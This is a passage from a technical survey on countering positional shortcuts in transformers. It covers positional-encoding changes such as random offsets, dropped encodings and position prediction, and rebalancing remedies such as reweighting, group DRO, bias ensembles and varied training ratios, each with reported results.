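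Kiyono and colleagues tested the method on English–German translation with K = 500. In one experiment they joined ten neighbouring sentences into each training sequence. They then took 10,000 of these sequences, moved the first sentence to the end, and scored its translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The score of the model with ordinary absolute positions fell from 28.81 to 20.74, although it had trained on these sentences. The score of the model with random offsets fell only from 28.51 to 27.06.

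The next table gives BLEU scores on new text. The relative encoding adds learned vectors for the distance between two tokens.

| Training data | Absolute | Relative | Random offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.46 | 30.54 | 30.49 |
| No sentence longer than 50 word pieces | 29.22 | 29.86 | 29.80 |
| Ten sentences joined together | 38.23 | – | 39.09 |

The method caused almost no slowdown, while the relative encoding was about 9% slower and too slow to train on the joined sentences. Random offsets helped most with rare words, probably because each word appeared at more positions during training. Only the first row is an average of several runs, so the smaller differences in the other rows are less certain.

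Adding the same offset to every position does not prevent a shortcut based on distance, such as the one in Kawata and colleagues' copying task when the filler always has the same length. Rotary encoding is by design unaffected by a common offset, so the method now matters mainly for models with absolute position vectors.

### Sampling random positions

A model trained on 100-token sequences is not trained on index 101, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by drawing random indices from a range well beyond the training length and assigning them to the tokens in increasing order. The model is therefore trained on high indices and large gaps even though its training sequences are short. Across 15 synthetic reasoning tasks, this raised average accuracy on longer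 sequences by 12.0%.

The method failed when the researchers assigned the sampled indices in random order instead of sorting them, because the indices no longer showed which token came first. The maximum length also has to be known in advance, and the evidence comes only from synthetic tasks.

Random gaps should weaken some shortcuts that survive a common offset, because a head that attends four indices back would reach a different token, or none, each time. But the gaps also remove information that a task may need. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, for example, a model must report how many tokens separate two trigger words. With random gaps, it would have to count the tokens between them instead of subtracting their indices.

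Later work adapted the idea to current language models. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, sample continuous position values instead of whole numbers, which works with sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings. They report better results on longer inputs and on commonsense questions. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes an existing model using random positions together with YaRN, which slows the rotations of rotary encoding to fit longer texts. The range of positions starts moderate and widens during training.

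### Training without an encoding

Without a positional encoding, a causal model gets positional information only from its mask. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested whether such a model copies more flexibly. In their task, one control token marks the ten tokens before it, and a second marks where the model must reproduce them. In training, the distance between the two control tokens ranged from 15 to 25. The researchers then tested other distances but kept the context at 256 tokens, so the distance between the original and the copy was the only thing unfamiliar to the models, and all positions were familiar.

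All the models were accurate within the training range. Outside it, the model without an encoding did best, followed by the one with ALiBi and then the one with rotary encoding. This would be expected if the rotary model had learned to look back by familiar distances instead of finding the control token by its identity, but Nevermann and Gros did not examine the attention patterns. They also scored the models with teacher forcing, so after the first correct token, an induction head could help find the next one at any distance. The scores therefore do not measure only how well a model locates the start of the passage.

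The advantage depended on model size. Small models without a positional encoding struggled to learn the task even at the training distances, while explicit encodings were much more stable. When the researchers added a second copying task at distances of 45 to 55, models with ALiBi or no encoding became less accurate on the first task within its own training range, but models with rotary encoding did not.

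Language models also perform worse without a positional encoding. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text. The model without an encoding had a higher loss than the model with rotary encoding throughout training, and its final perplexity was 23.77, compared with 21.72. The difference is 0.09 nats per token, much larger than the 0.004 nats Haviv and colleagues found between no encoding and learned position vectors. The two studies used different encodings, data and model sizes, so there is no single figure for how much leaving out the encoding raises the loss.

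### Why an explicit encoding speeds up training

Since a causal model can recover position from its mask, Gelberg and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in optimisation. They defined a measure of how far attention favours particular positions, the attention positional bias:

A = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and the sums cover every position i and every j up to i. The numbers cᵢⱼ describe the pattern of interest and add up to zero for each i, so uniform attention scores zero. To measure attention to the current token, for example, c is 1 for that token and −1/(i − 1) for each earlier one. At the fourth position, the values of c are −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and 1. If the token gives itself 55% of its attention and each earlier token 15%, that position contributes 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, out of a maximum of 1.

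The gradient of A measures how quickly training could strengthen such a pattern. At initialisation, the gradients towards attending to the current token and to the previous one were far larger with rotary encoding than without it, and the gap increased with depth.

An input of identical tokens shows why. Without an encoding, all the keys are the same and so are all the values. Attention is therefore uniform, and changing the query and key weights has no effect, so their gradients are exactly zero in every layer. Rotary encoding turns the identical keys through different angles, which gives them different scores, so the gradients can be nonzero. The embeddings of real tokens differ, but they start as small random numbers and are therefore close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the embeddings differ by at most a small amount ε, then without an encoding both A and its query and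 key gradients are at most a constant times ε in every layer. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, but in their proof it grows exponentially with the number of layers, so for a deep network the measured gradients are better evidence than the bound.

This advantage may also partly explain why models learn positional shortcuts. An explicit encoding produces distinct attention patterns from the first training step, when the model can barely distinguish tokens by their content. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, position is highly available at this stage, while content is not.

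### Dropping the encoding after training

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that uses positional encoding as a temporary training aid. It trains a model with rotary encoding, removes the encoding from every layer, and then briefly continues training at the original context length. The table shows the effect of removing the encoding at different points in a 16,000-step run.

| Encoding removed | Final perplexity |
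|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Removing positional information after 14,000 training steps caused almost no increase in perplexity and required very little extra training. The resulting model also performed better on long texts. In rotary models, some pairs of coordinates rotate so slowly that they never complete a full turn within the training length, so longer inputs rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. Methods such as YaRN slow these pairs further to keep their angles within the training range. But heads that match content rely mostly on the slow pairs, so the change disrupts their attention to distant tokens.

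The researchers also converted SmolLM, a published model with 360 million parameters, and tested whether it could retrieve a number hidden in a long text. The table shows success rates in per cent at multiples of the original context length.

| Method | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary with YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| Rotary with LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| Encoding dropped | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

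The gain was much smaller on LongBench, a broad set of long-text tasks, where the model averaged 13.8 with the encoding dropped and 13.1 with YaRN. On ordinary short benchmarks, the converted model scored about the same as the original (53.4 and 53.1, respectively).

Removing the positional encoding from a finished model requires extra training. SmolLM recovered more than 95% of its performance within 5 billion tokens, under 1% of its original training, but the full conversions used 30 to 120 billion. Removing the encoding can also make training unstable. At a learning rate of 0.001, the final loss was 6.33, but normalising the queries and keys reduced it to 2.50. A lower learning rate gave 2.53 without normalisation. Longer inputs required a sharper softmax, and the researchers tuned its scale on held-out text of the target length.

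None of these experiments began with a model that was ignoring its input. If a model has already learned a positional shortcut, dropping the encoding will disrupt the shortcut at first, but the model could relearn it as training continues on the same data, because position is still available from the mask. Dropping the encoding late also leaves it in place early in training, when position has its head start.

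### Making position the target

*Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy* (Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict position from content. The model, MP3, receives the patches of an image without their positions and has to predict where each one belongs. It cannot use position as a shortcut because it has only content to work from.

The model predicted the positions of patches almost perfectly when all 196 patches of an image were available. The researchers made the task harder by letting each patch attend only to a random subset of the image's patches, which was a quarter of them in the main ImageNet experiments. After this pretraining, they replaced the position predictor with a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled images, with or without position vectors.

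| Training | ImageNet, with positions | ImageNet, without | CIFAR-100, with positions | CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.8% | 79.1% | 73.4% | 64.6% |
| Position prediction, then labels | 83.0% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 82.6% |

On ImageNet, the pretrained network without positions matched the ordinary network with them. The large gains on CIFAR-100 come partly from 2,000 additional passes through a small dataset. Another pretraining method, which reconstructs hidden patches, did about as well, so the benefit does not depend on predicting position. Zhai and colleagues say it is not entirely clear why predicting position helps classification.

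Speech was much harder. In one-second recordings of spoken keywords, divided into 100 frames, the model put only 4% of frames in the correct position. The researchers had to reveal the positions of a random 5% of frames to make the task useful. Pretraining then raised keyword accuracy from 91.9% to 94.2%, still below the 96.1% of a small convolutional network.

The method probably has two weaknesses as a remedy for shortcuts. If the second stage restores position vectors and trains on labels that position predicts, the model may still learn the shortcut. In a recording that drifts over time, the easiest way to predict position is to detect the drift, so pretraining could make a timing leak worse. The method also needs attention in both directions, because a causal mask would reveal much of the answer.

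### Which location rules survive at new lengths

Changing the encoding also affects which positional rules a model can carry over to longer sequences. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, worked this out for one attention head that uses position alone. Its score between positions i and j is

score(i, j) = φ(i)ᵀ W φ(j)

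where φ(i) is the encoding's description of position i and W contains the adjustable weights. They choose W so that the head attends to the right token at every position up to a training length of 20. They then apply the same W to a longer sequence and calculate

α = the share of new positions at which the highest score falls on the right token

This requires no transformer training or data. For a head that must attend to the previous token, rotary encoding gives α = 1 at length 60, because a score that peaks one token back at one position does so at every position. For a head that must attend to the first token, the fitted rotary score peaks at that token for only 8 of the 40 new positions, so α is 0.20.

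The general result for relative encodings applies to heads whose score is highest at a single distance. Such a head can extend a rule to ever longer sequences only if two conditions hold. The rule must require the same distance at all but a vanishing share of the new positions, and the encoding must be able to produce a peak at that distance while also solving the task at the training length. A single ALiBi head cannot meet the second condition when the rule is to attend to the previous token, because its penalty always gives the current token the highest score. With learned position vectors, by contrast, a head can attend to the third or sixth token at any length, because that token keeps its trained vector, but it cannot follow a target that moves among positions without trained vectors.

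Neither type of encoding can handle a distance that grows with the sequence, such as half its length. This matters for the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, who left relative encodings to future work. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the midpoint rule requires attending four places back from the second trigger, so distance 4 must score higher than distance 5. With four filler tokens, the reverse must hold. A single head that uses only relative position cannot satisfy both, so even two training lengths prevent it from learning the midpoint rule exactly, though several heads might still learn it.

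To test the theory, Han and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 12. The table compares α with the trained models' accuracy on the new positions at length 60.

| Token to find | Encoding | α | Accuracy: one layer, one head | Accuracy: two layers, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | Rotary | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Previous | Learned vectors | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
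| Previous | ALiBi | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| First | Learned vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First | Sinusoidal | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| First | None | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Half a sequence back | Rotary | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In models with one layer and one head, α perfectly separated the 6 combinations of task and encoding that generalised from the 29 that did not. It predicted no better than the existing rule of thumb that relative encodings generalise fixed distances and absolute encodings generalise fixed places, but it is useful because it explains that rule.

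Models with more layers and heads often succeed where the theory predicts failure, as in the ALiBi and no-encoding rows. Han and colleagues attribute these successes to the content channel, the part of the attention score that compares token vectors. From the second layer on, those vectors also carry position information from the causal mask, and this probably contributes to the successes.

The task that an induction head solves is the clearest case in which the answer depends on content. No fixed location rule can solve it, so α is zero for every encoding. Two-layer models learned it anyway, and their accuracy at length 60 was 0.84 with ALiBi, 0.43 with rotary encoding, 0.34 with no positional encoding, and about 0.26 with learned or sinusoidal vectors. The encoding still mattered because the induction head needs a reliable previous-token head.

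Other errors in the theory's predictions are unrelated to content. When the researchers slowed all the rotations to 3% of their normal speed, α was zero for a task that requires looking three places back, but the trained model scored 0.88. They have no explanation for this. The theory can also overestimate performance. For finding the first token with rotary encoding at length 30, α was 0.80, but trained models scored 0.13.

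Changing the encoding can make a general rule possible without making the model learn it. With the sinusoidal encoding, some choice of W finds the previous token at every length, but the W fitted to 20 positions succeeds at only 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128. The training lengths do not distinguish a rule that works at every length from one that fails on longer sequences.

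A positional rule that works at new sequence lengths may still be a shortcut. If the answer is always five positions back in training, an attention head with rotary embeddings can apply that rule at any length, so a test that lengthens the input but keeps the answer five positions back will not detect the shortcut.

### Position that remains in the mask and the input

These input-side changes all leave a causal model's mask in place. A random offset would not have prevented Moon and colleagues' "content-free position encoder", which used rotary encoding. Removing that encoding might have slowed the learning of the shortcut, but the model could still have estimated position from the mask. A model with attention in both directions avoids this problem but needs an encoding to tell the order of its tokens.

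Changing the positional encoding also cannot remove timing information from the input. Jayalath and Parker Jones examined a decoder whose overlapping input recordings revealed word timing. Random position indices would not have changed those recordings. To fix the problem, they decoded each word in isolation.

Hiding absolute position removes a shortcut, but it also removes information that many tasks need. In Han and colleagues' tests, one-layer models with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no encoding could not learn to report the third or sixth token, scoring at most 0.31 even at the training length. Models with learned or sinusoidal position vectors scored at least 0.98.

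## Changing the balance of training examples

Other remedies leave position available to the model but change how much each training example counts. The shortcut gives the right answer on shortcut-consistent examples and the wrong one on anti-shortcut examples, so only anti-shortcut examples penalise a model for relying on it. In the four-position task, 90% of labels are shortcut-consistent because they take the more likely value for their position.

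### Reweighting and subsampling

The standard advice is to make both kinds of example count equally, either by giving the rarer kind more weight in the loss or by discarding some of the more common kind. To reweight, researchers first divide the training set into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut cue. They then weight each example by 1/p_g, where p_g is the fraction of training examples in its group.

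In the four-position task, balancing gives each anti-shortcut label nine times the weight of a shortcut-consistent one. The weighted labels at every position are then half ones and half zeros, so using position no longer lowers the loss, and the best model uses only the sensor. But on new data with the old pattern, this model is right only 80.5% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that uses both position and the sensor. Balancing makes sense if the pattern may change, or if the model has to rely on the signal.

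Reweighting training examples often fails in large networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, point out that such a network can fit every training example, and once the loss on every example is zero, reweighting the examples doesn't change the total loss. The network can reach this point by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. They argue that training tends to favour the solution that needs the least memorisation. In their synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, 300 contradict the shortcut, while the best rule based on the intended features would get about 480 wrong, so the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise.

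They found the same problem in photographs of birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird. With reweighting, a small model had an error rate of 26.6% on its worst group, while models large enough to fit the whole training set had error rates of at least 42.4%. For large models, discarding most of the majority-group examples worked much better than reweighting, even when it left less than 5% of the data.

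### Training on the worst group

A related method minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in three tasks. In the last, a model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction.

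| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with background as the shortcut | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour, with gender as the shortcut | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs, with negation as the shortcut | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO also needs something to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Without this, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on hair colour. None of the three shortcuts was positional.

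### The share of anti-shortcut examples

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, varied the balance of training examples for a positional shortcut. They studied extractive question answering, in which a model receives a question and a passage and marks where the answer starts and ends. If the answer is always in the first sentence of the training passages, the model can learn to look only there.

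Models were first trained on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, or picking the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. On test questions that only one shortcut could solve, the models did best when that shortcut was looking in the first sentence. Their scores on these questions rose sharply within the first few hundred training steps.

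The researchers then changed the share of anti-shortcut examples in a training set of 5,000 questions. The language model BERT did equally well on questions with answers inside and outside the first sentence when about 70% of the training answers were outside it. A share of 50% was probably not enough because a passage has several sentences, so the first would still contain the answer much more often than any other. Raising the share beyond 70% lowered the scores on first-sentence questions. For the other two shortcuts, almost no share made the scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions equal. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) also found that models did worse on challenging questions as the share of shortcut questions in training rose.

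### Bias ensembles

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tried to remove the first-sentence shortcut without adding anti-shortcut examples. They trained BERT on 28,263 questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset, all with answers in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words, was 85.8 on new questions of this kind but 12.1 on the rest. When trained on a random sample of the same size, BERT scored 85.1 on all questions together.

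Their remedy was a bias ensemble, which combines the main model with a simple model of the shortcut during training. If the main model gives the possible answers probabilities p and the position-only model gives them b, the ensemble predicts

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This is called a product of experts because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. Training calculates the loss from p̂ but updates only the main model. At test time, the researcher removes the position-only model and uses p alone.

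The four-position task shows how this changes the gradient. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5, and the position-only model gives the likelier label 0.9. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the ensemble gives the correct label.

| Kind of example | Share | Slope per example: ordinary | Share × slope: ordinary | Slope per example: ensemble | Share × slope: ensemble |
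|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-consistent | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Anti-shortcut | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

In ordinary training, the shortcut-consistent examples push the model towards the positional rule nine times as strongly as the other examples push it away. In the ensemble, these two effects cancel, so training no longer pushes the main model towards the positional rule. The slope towards using the sensor also falls, from 0.305 to 0.11, but it is no longer outweighed by a stronger slope towards the positional rule.

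The next table shows BERT's F1 scores after training only on examples whose answer is in the first sentence. "Random positions" is the method from the previous section that assigns sorted random indices to the tokens.

| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Random positions | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Product of experts | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
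| Learned mixing | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The plain product helped little, but learned mixing almost solved the problem. It multiplies log b by a positive number g(x), which the network calculates for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The average of g during training was 7.42. This probably mattered because Ko and colleagues had set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, which made each first-sentence word only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as any later word. In a passage with 25 words in the first sentence and 100 after it, the first sentence would get a probability of only 40%, although it contained every training answer. The main model still had to learn the rest of the preference for the first sentence. With g = 7.42, the ratio is about 1,700 and the probability is 99.8%. The plain product probably failed because this bias model was too uncertain, so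 the result is weak evidence against the formula itself.

Learned mixing also worked on other datasets. When the training answers were all in the first sentence, it raised the score from 28.0 to 44.5 on news articles and from 56.8 to 72.8 on Google search queries. With the full SQuAD training set, in which answers are spread through the passage, it made almost no difference (88.4, compared with 88.6 without it).

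### Bias models that need less prior knowledge

A fixed table of answer positions works only if the researcher knows which positions are common. In *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), the shortcut was the answer's position relative to the nearest word that also appears in the question. The researchers trained a second BERT as the bias model, and its only input was which passage words appeared in the question. It could learn any preference for relative positions, so the researchers did not have to specify one in advance.

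When every training answer came after its nearest shared word, ordinary BERT scored 71.6 on answers directly before a shared word and 88.4 on answers directly after one. With the trained bias model and learned mixing, the scores were 82.7 and 86.3. A hand-written rule with learned mixing better preserved the score on answers after a shared word, but reached only 72.4 on answers before one. With the plain product, the same rule lowered the score on answers before a shared word to 25.2.

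In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a bias model without specifying the shortcut it should learn. It was a small language model with 4 million parameters, trained on the same full inputs as the main model. They expected its limited capacity to make it learn mostly shortcuts. Combining the two models in an ensemble raised the main model's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on sentence pairs designed so that heavy word overlap suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

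The bias model can't be too strong. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the misleading pairs right but only 3% of the pairs for which word overlap gave the correct answer. It had apparently learned to contradict the bias model. A weak model would probably learn a first-sentence shortcut, because models pick it up quickly, but it might also learn some of the content the main model needs.

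Using a separate bias model also adds computation to training, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes. A table of positions avoids most of this added computation, and Ko and colleagues reported training times similar to ordinary training.

### Several shortcuts at once

As in contrastive training, removing one shortcut can expose another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, developed a method for data with several shortcuts, none of which the researcher has to identify. It uses two models with the same architecture:

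1. The source model trains on the labels with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, because models that rely on shortcuts tend to be overconfident.
2. The target model trains on the labels and on the source model's probabilities. The method hides a random 10–20% of positions in its attention, so that it cannot depend on one fixed region, and aligns its attention elsewhere with that of the source model.

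On misleading sentence pairs of the kind Sanh and colleagues used, MiMu raised accuracy from 61.5% to 70.7%. Reweighting reached 69.2% and a product of experts 67.9%, although both used hand-made features describing the word overlap. In a second test, models had to decide whether two sentences with many shared words had the same meaning. MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6%, but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 85.2% to 69.8%. Reweighting, which used information about the shortcut, did better overall, with 50.6% on pairs with different meanings and 89.2% on pairs with the same meaning.

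For images, Zhao and colleagues gave each class its own watermark in training, then tested the model with misleading backgrounds and watermarks together. MiMu raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.7%. They note that it works less well on combined shortcuts than on single ones, and they did not test a positional shortcut. Hiding attention positions might discourage a model from always reading the same place, but the target model could copy this behavior if the source model has learned it.

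### When unbalanced data work better

Some small transformers did worst when trained on balanced data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) gave models five integers from 0 to 19 and asked whether their sum was odd or even. The positional shortcut was to check only whether the first number was odd or even. The shortcut works for 7, 4, 12, 3, 9 because the first number and the sum, 35, are both odd. It fails if the last number is changed to 10, because the sum becomes 36.

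The experiment varied the share r of shortcut-consistent examples among 16,384 training sequences. A run counted as generalising if, at any check during 15,000 epochs, it got all 2,048 anti-shortcut test sequences right. The table shows how many of 30 runs generalised.

| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| One layer, two heads | 1 | 10 | 1 |
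| Two layers, one head | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 20 | 23 |

At r = 0.5, the first number gives no information about the label. At r = 0.9, it is exactly as informative as position in the four-position task. At this value, most two-layer models went on to learn the full rule, while nearly all one-layer models kept relying on the shortcut.

**Shortcut saturation.** Chou and Hoang's explanation is that a model that has learned the shortcut has a low loss on shortcut-consistent examples, so their gradients shrink, while the anti-shortcut examples it gets wrong still produce large gradients. Based on the number of examples of each kind, the anti-shortcut gradients should be at least r/(1 − r) times as large as the others, or 9 times at r = 0.9. They measured this ratio on a related task, where the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. At the end of training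 with r = 0.9, the ratio averaged 8.8 in models with one layer and one head, and 16.8 in models with two layers and two heads. In the larger models at r = 0.5, it was 0.99. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer can use the stronger signal to learn the full rule while the first layer keeps the shortcut.

But at r = 0.9, a ratio of 9 doesn't by itself push a model off the shortcut. The ratio compares the average gradient for each kind of example, and the training set contains nine times as many shortcut-consistent examples, so the total gradients cancel. We would expect a ratio of about 9 in a model that has settled on the shortcut, and the trapped one-layer models were close to that. The higher ratio in the two-layer models may partly result from generalising, since the researchers measured it at the end of training.

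The slopes of 0.1 and 0.9 in the product-of-experts example also have a ratio of 9. A separate frozen model supplies the positional prediction in that example, so the main model never has to learn it. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the network learns the shortcut itself and then has to stop relying on it.

There is less evidence about the mechanism for the positional shortcut. In two-layer, two-head models at r = 0.9, attention to the first number peaked at 0.67 on average and fell to 0.31 by the time a run generalised. Most of the other analysis concerned the largest-number shortcut. All of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not intervene on the gradients or the attention to see whether generalisation followed.

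Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with three possible labels, the remainders when the sum is divided by 3, so an uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time. With the first number as the shortcut, two-layer, two-head models generalised in 28 of 30 runs at r = 0.15, none at r = 0.33 and 27 at r = 0.5. The first number is informative even at r = 0.15, because it usually indicates which answer is wrong.

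These results support the idea that an informative cue helps, but they fit saturation less well. At r = 0.5, a model that follows the first number is wrong half the time, and r/(1 − r) is only 1. The effect was also much weaker when the shortcut was the largest number, and the same models generalised in 8, 1 and 5 runs. Models with one layer and one head did better at r = 0.5, generalising in 15 runs.

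Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made generalisation less stable. In the largest-number task at r = 0.9, increasing it from 0.1 to 0.4 only reduced the number of successful two-layer, two-head runs from 23 to 21, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance. The table counts a run as successful if the model found the full rule, even if it later lost it.

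The failure with balanced data may be specific to tasks like this one. Knowing four of the five numbers gives no information about whether the sum is odd, so learning part of the content rule doesn't help a model predict the answer. On the largest-number task, made easier by using integers from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head models generalised in all ten runs at every ratio, including r = 0.5. Balanced placement of evidence also worked well in the dense retrievers of Yu and colleagues, which could learn from partial matches in content.

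Chou and Hoang tested the balance that subsampling aims for, but they did not test subsampling, reweighting or group DRO. Their result is a reason to compare several ratios when a content rule is hard to learn, but it is not a reason to abandon balancing in general.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Knowledge of the shortcut | Anti-shortcut examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, subsampling, group DRO | The group of every training example | Necessary |
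| Ensemble with a position-only model | That position is the cue | Necessary if position gives the whole answer |
| Ensemble with a weak model | None | Necessary if the shortcut gives the whole answer |
| MiMu | None | Not necessary in the watermark tests |
| Unbalanced data | None, except to choose the ratio | 10% in the main experiment |

Ko and colleagues needed no anti-shortcut examples because the first-sentence rule only narrows the answer to one sentence. The model still has to find the words in that sentence that answer the question, so every example teaches it something about content. If a shortcut gives the whole answer every time, the bias model predicts every example correctly with full confidence, and the main model receives almost no gradient. Sanh and colleagues observed this effect after adding a marker to 20,000 sentence pairs that usually indicated the correct label. Their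 ensemble was more accurate than an ordinarily trained model when the marker was right at least 60% of the time, but its accuracy also dropped as the marker approached perfect reliability.

A bias ensemble would not help in the copying task of Kawata and colleagues. A position-only bias model would do no better than chance, and one that copied the middle token would be right on every training example, leaving the main model nothing to learn. Varying the sequence lengths works for this task without a bias model.
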